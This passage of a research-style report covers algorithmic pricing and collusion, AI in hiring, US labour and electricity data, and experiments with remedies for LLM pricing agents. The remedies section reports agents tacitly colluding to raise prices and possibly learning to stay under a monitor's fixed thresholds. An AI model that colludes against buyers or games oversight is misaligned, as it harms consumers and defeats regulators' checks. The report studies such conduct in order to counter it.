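Suppose a blender costs $40 everywhere, and three rival shops have set their software to match Amazon's price. If Amazon raises its price to $44, the others soon do too, and no shop loses customers to a cheaper one. Each rival's program has followed its owner's instructions, and the companies have not communicated. If the allegations are true, Nessie is a real case of the collusion pattern, and Amazon deliberately exploited other firms' simple rules.

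No court has ruled on whether they are. A campaign page, Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, gives the federal trial date as 29 March 2027 and says that Amazon asked the judge in October 2026 to dismiss part of the case. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes an argument over whether delays in a California case against Amazon should push the federal trial back.

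### What the law reaches

Cartel law generally requires an agreement, so the German petrol stations probably didn't break it even if their software raised prices. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any petrol brand or software company. The FTC's Nessie claim relies instead on a broader ban on "unfair methods of competition", which doesn't require an agreement but is less tested.

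In response to the rent cases, San Francisco in 2024 banned rent software that uses competitors' private data, and New York State passed a wider law in October 2025. The New York law covers programs that combine data from several landlords and recommend rents, whether the data are private or public. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such advice breaks the law, so prosecutors don't need evidence that landlords met in secret. RealPage sued in November to block the law, arguing that it restricts speech.

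California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry, but high prices alone don't violate it. It covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. Using one is illegal if it is part of a conspiracy or if someone coerces another firm into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs no longer have to rule out, when they file, that the firms acted independently.

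None of these laws covers the case where the economic evidence is most worrying. If two petrol stations each buy their own program, and the programs read public prices and learn to match every cut, the stations haven't conspired or coerced anybody. New York's ban on shared software doesn't cover petrol. Since 2023, however, Germany's cartel office has been able to order changes in a market where competition is seriously failing, even if no firm has broken the law. It must first complete an inquiry into the industry.

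Clark and Ershov describe two more direct approaches. A regulator could forbid particular rules in pricing code, or test a program in a simulated market before firms use it and reject it if it punishes price cuts. Both are easier with software than with human managers, whose intentions nobody can read. But an honest shop may also match competitors' prices to stay competitive, so a regulator would need a way to distinguish this from collusion.

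### Races between high-speed traders

On a stock exchange, dealers called market makers continuously offer to buy and sell shares, and they earn the spread, the gap between the two prices. Suppose a market maker offers a share at £10.00, and news from another market makes it worth £10.04. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while other high-speed traders try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins, even if the next is only a few millionths of a second behind.

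If the market maker loses 4 pence a share on 200 shares a day in such races, and sells 1,000 shares a day to ordinary investors, it has to charge those investors, who never see the races, 0.8 pence more per share to break even. Each firm also has to spend heavily on faster equipment because the others do. Everyone who owns shares through a pension fund is in the same position as the residents in the example of the ten delivery trucks.

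Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured this cost in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data record only successful trades and cancellations, so the researchers obtained the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts. They counted a race when several firms went after the same offer at almost the same time and at least one succeeded and one failed. They valued each race by comparing the price in the race with the price shortly afterwards.

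Shares in large companies each had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading. A typical race was worth only half the smallest possible price step, and six firms had more than 80% of the wins and losses. Together, the races worked like a tax of about 0.005% on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. The researchers estimate that eliminating races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange, so it is much less certain than the counts in London.

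Computerised trading also has benefits, which the London study does not measure. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in 2011 that it had narrowed spreads on large American companies' shares. An exchange could remove the reward for speed and keep the rest of computerised trading by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them all at once, as Budish and colleagues have proposed.

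Trading programs can also trigger selling by other programs. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. According to the official inquiry, one program was selling futures contracts at 9% of recent trading volume regardless of price, and it sold even faster as high-speed traders raised the volume by reselling those contracts to each other.

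### Cover letters

In hiring, the race is to signal that you are a strong applicant. In a simple example, five strong and five weak applicants want the same job. A tailored cover letter takes a strong applicant fifteen minutes and a weak one an evening, so only the strong ones write one, and the employer can get a strong worker by picking any of them. Then a free tool writes tailored letters in seconds. Anyone who doesn't use it looks lazy, so all ten do, and the letters no longer help the employer choose. A strong applicant's chance drops from one in five to one in ten, and the employer gets a weak worker half the time. No applicant can improve matters by giving up the tool alone.

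On Freelancer.com, people bid for short jobs such as building a website. In April 2023, the site gave workers on its higher-priced plans a button that wrote a cover letter for them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies 5.8 million applications from the months before and after, and measures how closely each letter's keywords matched the job description.

Workers who used the button sent much better-tailored letters, and those who had written the most generic letters before gained the most. But a better-tailored letter soon added 52% less to a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer, and tailoring was no longer linked to getting the job. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than newcomers.

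People who didn't use the button were also harmed, because tailoring's effect on replies fell by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the button. The tool's users seem to have caused this harm, although some letters written without the button may have come from ChatGPT, whose much-improved GPT-4 version had appeared a month earlier.

Employers gave workers' past ratings 22% more weight than before when deciding whom to reply to. That helped them cope, and Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of hires or in wages. But it puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no ratings. First-time jobseekers and college applicants have even less to rely on.

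The number of hires can also stay stable while the mix of people hired changes. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from applicants' letters. Before language models, a clearly better-tailored letter had helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Without that signal, employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because applicants could compete only on price. Employers were hardly worse off, because lower wages made up for worse matches. The total loss was only about 1%, so the main effect was to move work from more able people to less able ones.

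Writing help doesn't always make it harder for employers to judge applicants. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, ran a trial with nearly half a million jobseekers. Those who got software that corrected the writing in their CVs were 8% more likely to find work, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. Fixing mistakes may make a person's skills easier to see. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* suggests that the effect depends on who gains most from the help, which could reconcile the results. If experts gain most, employers can tell people apart more easily, but on Freelancer.com the weakest letter writers gained most.

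Freelancer.com also limits how many applications a worker can send each month, which may be why the tool didn't cause a flood there. Fortune (2025) reports that applications through LinkedIn, by contrast, rose by more than 45% in a year, partly because of AI, to an average of 11,000 a minute. The head of Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, calls the result an "AI doom loop", in which applicants and recruiters both automate more and trust each other less. Automation on the employer's side can also drive people away. In a trial with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found that about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would do the matching.

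### Job posts that lead nowhere

Employers can also make a signal less informative. In 2023, a large online job market randomly offered some new employers a first draft of their job post written by GPT-3.5, while others wrote their own. In *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) followed 181,962 employers and found that three-quarters of those offered a draft took it.

In the updated results of *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), employers given an AI tool for writing job posts spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to finish and publish a post, but they didn't hire more people. The group with the tool received 106,565 additional applications, many of them for the extra posts. If each application took ten minutes to write, jobseekers spent nearly 18,000 hours on them without getting more jobs in total. Wiles and Horton estimate that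 the loss per post was six times the value of the time employers saved.

MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* explains how this happened. Before the tool, a long and detailed post usually meant that an employer had put time into it and was serious about hiring. With AI, posts were all about the same length, and people who were only curious about who was available could publish one with little effort. The drafts were also vaguer, and tended to describe an experienced go-getter where an employer might have asked for four years' experience with a particular programming language.

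Wiles suggests charging employers ten cents or a dollar to use the tool. A serious employer would barely notice the fee, but one with no plan to hire might not bother. The fee would replace the effort of writing, which used to discourage such employers.

This evidence is stronger than that from the petrol or rent studies because access to the tool was random. But it only covers the effect on new employers in one market over a few weeks. Applicants might later learn to ignore polished posts, just as employers on Freelancer.com learned to ignore polished letters.

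### From simpler software to language-model agents

The hiring studies apply most directly to AI agents because they concern language models. However, they used 2023 models that only wrote text, and a person still chose where to apply. An agent that also found vacancies and sent applications would remove the remaining effort. It could also find suitable jobs that its user would have missed, a possible benefit that none of these trials tested.

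The petrol study's findings apply less well to language models. The programs in that study seem to have needed about a year to raise margins, while language models in the pricing experiments often charged high prices from the first round. Shops that switched to language models might therefore raise prices sooner. But most of the models that Tran and Yu tested didn't punish price cuts, whereas the German stations appear to, so a competitor could undercut the models more easily.

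RealPage's rent-setting system drew on private information from competing landlords. Many rival shops may soon use the same language model, but that wouldn't by itself recreate RealPage's system. An AI service that learned from competing shops' sales records would come much closer.

Replying first was an advantage in Microsoft's simulated marketplace. Unless customers' agents learn to wait and compare offers, this could start a race for speed like the one between traders, though a slower one, because language models take far longer than millionths of a second to respond.

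## What data show about work, income and the cost of living

The scenarios in which people lose influence over the economy depend on three changes that statisticians can measure. Employers would need fewer people, a smaller share of output would reach households, and automated businesses would outbid people for scarce resources. The United States has the most detailed data on all three. Its electricity prices may show whether businesses are outbidding people, because data centres and homes share the same grids.

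### Young workers in exposed jobs

In August 2025, three Stanford economists reported that employment of young Americans was falling in jobs where AI can do much of the work. Their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026. The data come from ADP, a company that runs other firms' payrolls, and cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month.

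The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young people's employment in the exposed jobs had grown by 10% too, it would have gone from 100 to 110 instead of to 89, so it is 19% lower than it would have been. By the same measure the gap was 15% in July 2025. (The 13% and 16% in earlier versions of the paper come from a different calculation.)

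Older workers in the same jobs show no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6% across the sample, and by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no sign that AI is displacing workers across the economy. The young workers they worry about make up less than a tenth of the sample.

Employers have hired fewer of these young people but mostly haven't dismissed those they already employed. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere. Salaries hardly changed.

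Employment trends also differ by how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to hand over a task or to get help with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly get help. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where users mostly get help.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and degrees

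The timing proves little by itself. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies had hired far more people than they needed during the pandemic. Either could explain why young programmers have trouble finding jobs.

One check is to compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones that are about equally sensitive to interest rates. If interest rates caused the gap, it should shrink in that comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for several rival explanations, using firms with records back to 2018:

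| What the comparison accounts for | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed fifth of jobs minus least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept growing long after rates peaked. A fall in demand for programmers should have hurt experienced ones too.

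Over-hiring is harder to rule out. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer jobs. It also remains, though its size varies, when they compare workers within the same firm in the same month, so that company-wide cuts don't count as an effect of AI. Exposed jobs gained ground during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they were back to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs. The later fall therefore took them below where they started, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

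Education is the most serious difficulty. Accounting for it halves the gap. With all three factors included, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true gap could be zero. The job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so accounting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours AI as the explanation, but they describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

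### Is the effect visible elsewhere?

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. It compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree, two groups that high interest rates or a general slowdown should also affect. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't rise significantly compared with either group or with earlier summers. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

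This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. A graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop counts as employed. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss in more exposed ones. So young people may be losing access to particular careers without becoming unemployed. That is bad for them, but it is not what the disempowerment argument predicts for people in general.

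Surveys also include far fewer young workers than payroll records do. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the household survey to follow people from one month to the next. The rate at which young people without work entered the most exposed jobs had barely changed relative to people aged 30 to 49, but the margin of error was so wide that this relative rate could have fallen by more than a quarter. However, the payroll sample consists mostly of larger firms that survived the whole period, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap they found is bigger than the one in national surveys.

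France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms. The French data make a purely American explanation less likely, but they don't rule out interest rates as a cause, since rates rose in Europe at about the same time.

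### Why layoff announcements are weak evidence

Companies sometimes announce that AI has made part of their staff unnecessary, but these announcements could overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 has a good reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because investors would rather hear about a successful new technology than a past mistake. A company that sells AI can also use its own layoffs as advertising. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because they fear bad publicity. The announcements also don't show whether a company would have cut the same jobs without AI.

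If the effect comes mainly through hiring, announcements will leave out most of it, because companies don't announce jobs they decide not to advertise.

Surveys of workers can also miss AI's effects on employment, because people who lost their jobs may not know why, and people who were never hired have no job loss to report. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or otherwise advance, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). There may also be more layoffs than the payroll data suggest, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tentative evidence from California of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

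### Labour's share of output

Kulveit and colleagues start from an economy in which about 60% of income is pay for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the US labour share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The two figures aren't comparable, because the official series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of national output. It excludes the government, where pay accounts for most of the measured output. So labour's share has not simply dropped from 60% to 53%, but the official series has certainly fallen over time:

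| Quarter | Labour share, US non-farm business |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 54.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

*A new low for American workers*, from Popular Information, gives the figures for 2000 and early 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported the one for 2025. The government has since revised the data from 2021 onwards, so the recent changes are approximate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first announced a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, but the revision must have raised it to at least 53.0%.

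Most of the decline in labour's share of US income came too early for AI agents to have caused it. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that in 2022 a broader measure of labour's share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression (quoted in Jayakumar, 2026, *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay*). *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent gap between profits and pay mainly to earlier automation, capital spending and slower hiring after the pandemic.

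The share fell by about 0.4 points a year on average from 2000 to 2026, but by 1.6 points in the five quarters after mid-2025, about three times as fast. The share would reach 20% in 80 years at the average pace and in about 26 years at the recent pace. However, it also fell quickly in the early 2000s and after the financial crisis, and neither fall continued at that speed.

People also aren't working less. Over the latest year, total hours in these businesses rose by 0.2%, output per hour by 2.1%, and pay per hour by 1.0% after inflation. Workers gained, but less than their employers did. This looks like mild relative disempowerment rather than an end to demand for human work.

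### Money that reaches households without wages

Household consumption was about 68% of US output in 2025, close to the 70% that Kulveit and colleagues start from. This share has stayed within a few percentage points of that level since 2000, while labour's share of business output has fallen by almost 11 points. Households have kept up their spending partly through dividends, pensions and government benefits, and the official measure of consumption also includes medical care that public insurance pays for.

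Firms still have to make things that households want, so the data so far don't support this part of the disempowerment argument. But less of the money that households spend now depends on people's work, which is a change in the direction that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The national total for household spending also can't show whether rich households are spending more while poor ones spend less.

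These shares by themselves are a poor measure of how well people live. In Germany, employees' pay and household consumption were each a little over half of output in 2024. In China, household consumption was only about 40%, because the country invests so much, but Chinese families are much richer than a generation ago. An investment boom in data centres could likewise lower the American consumption share for several years, even if the data centres eventually serve people.

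For the data to support the argument, labour's share of income would have to keep falling through good years and bad, and fall furthest in the industries that adopt AI most. Hours worked would have to fall too, because high profits can lower labour's share even when everyone's work is still needed. Household consumption would also have to decline as a share of output and not recover once the new buildings and machines were in use. Together, these trends would be evidence only of relative disempowerment. The data would show absolute disempowerment only if people without property could buy less food, housing and energy than before.

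### How a data centre changes an electricity bill

A new data centre can lower or raise its neighbours' electricity prices. Suppose a utility has $100 million a year in fixed costs, mainly for power lines and equipment, and sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours. Its customers must pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour towards those costs. A new data centre then buys another 250 gigawatt-hours. If connecting it adds $10 million a year, the charge falls to 8.8 cents, because the fixed costs are spread over more electricity. If connecting it adds $40 million, the charge rises to 11.2 cents. The result also depends on whether the regulator lets the utility spread the new costs over all customers or makes the data centre pay them. The extra demand can also raise the market price of the power itself.

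Researchers have tried to measure the net effect of data centres on electricity prices, but they can't simply compare places with and without data centres, because companies may choose places where power is cheap. To avoid this problem, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute, which is funded largely by utilities, uses a 1947 plan for interstate highways. Telephone and internet companies later laid fibre-optic cable along many of those roads, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres. The plan should have little influence on today's electricity prices, apart from its effects on population and business, which the study accounts for separately.

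*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) linked the arrival of data centres to utilities' prices, investments and dealings with regulators. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes work by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, who estimated what 42 utilities would have charged without the data centres added in their areas.

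| Study | Years | Effect on household electricity prices |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 2015–2024 | −3.5% for each doubling of data centre capacity |
| Meeks and colleagues | 2010–2024 | +2.1% |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine | 2020–2025 | +$1.70 per megawatt-hour |

The increase in the last row adds $1.70 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. That is about 4% of the price rise over those five years. Industrial customers faced a larger increase of $5.40 per megawatt-hour. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared areas of the state that gained a data centre with others that had similar bills beforehand. It found an increase of about 90 cents a month, too small to distinguish from chance.

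### The dispute over causes

US residential electricity prices have risen by 33% since 2019, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm. In a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026), Netessine attributes the rise mostly to gas prices, an ageing grid, and the cost of preparing for storms and wildfires and repairing the damage they cause. He was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, though his team received no research funding from the companies involved.

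A Cornell study published in November 2026 suggests a higher cost to households than Rana and colleagues' $1.70, but not wildly higher. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You examined four large power grids and estimated that data centres' growth required $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025. Data centres paid only 38% of this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), and most of the remaining $5.13 billion fell on residents. If all of that $5.13 billion came equally from the roughly 130 million American households, each would pay a little over $3 a month, though households on those four grids would pay more. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that poorer, rural households carried a disproportionate share.

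Much of the disagreement comes from studying different places. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves an area that includes northern Virginia, where data centres are especially common. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand peaks. The consultancy E3 attributes about half of one steep rise in auction prices to growing demand, mostly from data centres, and the rest to retiring power stations and changes in the auction rules. These payments are only part of a household's bill. In earlier work for Virginia's legislature, E3 found no evidence that data centres had historically passed their costs on to residents.

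The period studied also matters, because EPRI's data end in 2024, when many grids still had spare capacity. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates* points out that utilities now face shortages of turbines and transformers, so new supply costs more. If demand for AI then fell short of expectations, the remaining customers would have to pay for equipment that nobody needed. Bills can also take years to reflect new construction, because utilities must ask regulators before raising rates. Fortune (2026) reports that PJM expects consumers to pay $6.3 billion more over the next three years, mostly because of data centres.

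These effects are much smaller than the sixfold price rise in the land example. A 2.1% increase adds about $3 to a $150 bill. Electricity supply can also grow, and public officials help decide who pays for the grid. Some households are already paying more because of data centres, but nobody has shown that automated firms are making electricity unaffordable for people in general.

### What national figures can't show about agents

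The evidence that employers need fewer people is limited to young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and AI may be only part of the reason. Labour's share of output is falling, but household spending isn't falling with it. The effect on electricity costs is small, and its direction varies by place and period.

None of these data record which agents dealt with each other. An occupation counts as exposed if a language model could do much of its work, whether one employee uses a chatbot or a thousand agents negotiate without supervision. A grid operator can measure a data centre's total electricity demand, but that total doesn't show how much went to running shopping agents rather than streaming films or training a model. Most of the data also come from years in which people used AI mainly as an assistant, so they are weak evidence about an economy in which agents trade mainly with each other.

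The figures aren't yet enough to test the Layoff Trap's prediction that mass layoffs will reduce profits either. There haven't been mass layoffs, so the record American corporate profits of 2026, at 14.9% of output, don't contradict it. The national total also combines all industries, so rising profits in one could offset falling profits in another. A test would need to link each firm's sales to its competitors' layoffs, and separate customers lost to a cheaper rival from customers who stopped buying because they had lost their wages.

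## Experiments that test remedies

Researchers go back to simulations to test remedies, because data on wages and prices can show that people are losing out but not what would help them. The researchers change the agents' instructions, their profits, the sellers they face, the rules, or the agents themselves. Several of these trials use the pricing game with two sellers, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

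### Telling agents not to collude

The easiest remedy to apply is an extra sentence in the agent's instructions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al., 2026) tested this by telling agents to avoid both deliberate and tacit collusion while keeping long-run profit as their top priority.

| Model | Instructions | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
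| Small DeepSeek model | Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Small DeepSeek model | Maximise profit, avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit, avoid collusion | 1.47 | 0.00 |

The sentence worked perfectly with GPT-5.4 but backfired with the small model, where buyers paid more and sellers earned less. Two sellers charging a steady 1.90 would have made nearly the monopoly profit, so the small model's prices must have been erratic. Adding Wikipedia's description of how cartels work raised its average price to 2.07. Telling it that the government was monitoring its behaviour lowered the price only slightly, to 1.62.

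Telling agents to avoid collusion can also push prices below the competitive level. When Keppo and colleagues gave two patient GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, prices fell from 57% above that level to 29% below it, close to cost. A firm at that price earns about a tenth of what it would earn under ordinary competition, so few firms would keep the instruction voluntarily. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that authorities could check which instructions a firm really uses.

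GPT-5 Mini reacted differently in *Institutional AI*, where two firms each sell two products and can avoid competing by taking one product each. A written ban on collusion and market division made the model's average collusion score slightly worse, and made almost no difference across all the models tested. In a pricing game, an agent can obey such a ban by lowering its price. How to obey may be less obvious when the agent chooses how much of each product to make. A ban also leaves the agent's profits unchanged, so an agent that tries a high price still sees in the next round's figures that its profit rose.

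### A warning, a penalty and a new competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with two stronger remedies. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 played the pricing game for 300 rounds, using one of Fish and colleagues' two wordings. The first stresses profitability, and the second mentions that low prices sell more. Garra ran each combination seven times and averaged the prices of the last 50 rounds.

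| Remedy | Price, first wording | Runs above the competitive price, first wording | Price, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 |
| Expected-damages penalty | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 |
| New competitor | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 |

The warning and the penalty both lowered prices under the first wording, but the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. Changing the wording had a larger effect than either. With no regulator, agents charged 1.40 after reading that low prices sell more.

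Suppose collusion adds 30 to a firm's profit, and a firm that gets caught pays damages of three times that gain, or 90. If the chance of detection is p, collusion is worth 30 − 90p on average. That is 12 at a 20% chance, zero at one third and −15 at 50%, so collusion stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches one third. If the damages were smaller than the gain, collusion would be profitable even if detection were certain. The settlements in the tenants' case against RealPage may have been smaller than the gain.

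Garra's version spreads the damages over time. After each round, a program calculates each firm's overcharge by multiplying the units it sold by the amount its price exceeded 1.47. It adds 15% of this to a running total, which otherwise shrinks by a tenth each round. The program also sets a chance of detection, which rises if prices have been high over the last 25 rounds or have just gone up. It then multiplies the chance by the running total and deducts the result from the firm's profit. The agents could see that high prices earned less than before, but they never saw the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they suspected a regulator.

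If both firms keep their prices steady, Garra's formula works out as follows:

| Both firms charge | Profit before penalty | Chance of detection | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 22.3 | 2% | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.65 | 28.9 | 17% | 2.0 | 26.9 |
| 1.80 | 32.7 | 44% | 8.8 | 23.9 |
| 1.93 | 33.7 | 66% | 16.3 | 17.4 |

Charging the monopoly price now leaves the firms worse off than competing, but moderate collusion is still profitable. Two agents that both charged 1.65 would each earn a fifth more than under competition. Garra's agents mostly settled on lower prices than that, but more capable agents might find the profitable range. A regulator could make that range unprofitable with harsher settings, which Garra describes as adjustable. It is less clear how a regulator would know the competitive price, which is 1.47 in the simulation. Garra could calculate it because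 the simulation's designers wrote the formula for demand, but regulators of real markets have no such formula.

The new competitor was a program that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round. A third seller takes customers from the other two, so the competitive price for the two agents falls to 1.39, and even a single owner of both would charge only 1.56. Economists would therefore expect much of the drop from 1.73 with any additional seller. But the agents' prices fell below even the new competitive price. The program was also an unusually helpful competitor, because it didn't need to make a profit and couldn't learn to raise its prices along with the others.

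Riemer and colleagues also tried fines, but let a language model set them. This "warden" saw the firms' prices and profits and was told to bring prices down while fining as little as possible. With two sellers, the profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.39, a change well within the margin of error, and with three sellers it rose. The warden took about 4% of the two sellers' profits. Garra's penalty took a similar share, about 5%, in the last 50 rounds under the first wording, but prices fell much further. The models differ, but a likely reason is that Garra's deductions rose predictably with the price, so an agent could learn from them.

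### A public rulebook with fines

*Institutional AI*, published in January 2026, combines fines with published rules. Its central idea is a governance graph, a public file that lists every status a firm can have, what moves a firm from one status to another, and the consequences of each status. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended. It can move back towards active, for instance by earning credits for good behaviour.

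One program, the Oracle, checks public data on quantities and market shares for signs of collusion. It tests whether firms change output in the same direction at the same time, whether their output becomes suspiciously similar, whether one firm dominates a product, and whether each firm specialises. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. A second program, the Controller, can impose only the sanctions listed in the file and records each one in a log that nobody can edit. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%. Suspended firms produce nothing for several rounds. Every round, the agents receive a notice of their status and how to improve it.

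In the earlier experiment that this one builds on, firms can earn more by dividing the market. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and a product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity sold. If both firms compete in both products, the price is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. A fine of 35% of that profit would cost a firm 630, so the chance of being fined would have to be at least 56% to cancel the gain of 356. With a fine of 100%, a 20% chance would be enough.

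The experiment compared the rulebook with a written ban and with no rules, in 90 runs each. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, paired with themselves and with each other.

| | No rules | Written ban only | Rulebook with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Total profit, thousands | 80 | 77 | 67 |

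The rulebook lowered the average score for every pairing, but the agents rarely behaved well from the start. Of the 90 runs, 81 led to at least one sanction, and the programs issued 427 fines in total.

The result is less decisive than it looks, because the collusion score depends on specialisation and market concentration, two of the things the Oracle punishes. Agents could have learned to avoid those signs without competing harder. Profits fell too, but fines account for part of that, and the paper doesn't report how much buyers saved. The agents under the rulebook also received a new notice every round, while the written ban never changed, so the reminders may explain some of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

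### Mediators

Fines discourage bad choices after agents are in the market. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue for intervening earlier, when firms decide which agents to build. They treat that decision as a game, which a mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, can change by banning a tool, offering payments, recommending choices or deciding what information to reveal.

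In one of their examples, two firms send agents to negotiate a contract. Each firm can pay for a strong model or use a cheap one. The second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which helps it win a larger share of the deal. Each cell shows the first firm's payoff and then the second's:

| | First firm: strong | First firm: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Second firm: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
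| Second firm: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Second firm: strong + tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Second firm: cheap + tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first firm always does better with the cheap model, and the second always does better with the cheap model and the tool. With these choices they earn 7.80 in total, although each would earn more if both used strong models and no tool. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but their total rises to 8.47. The first firm gains 0.72 and the second loses 0.05, so the second would oppose the ban unless the first shared some of its gain.

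A promise of payment can change behaviour even if the mediator never has to pay. Suppose two firms need to use the same message format but prefer different ones. A mediator could promise the first firm a large bonus if it uses its preferred format and the second firm doesn't. The first firm will then certainly use that format, so the second adopts it too, and no bonus is due. This works only if both firms believe the mediator's promise.

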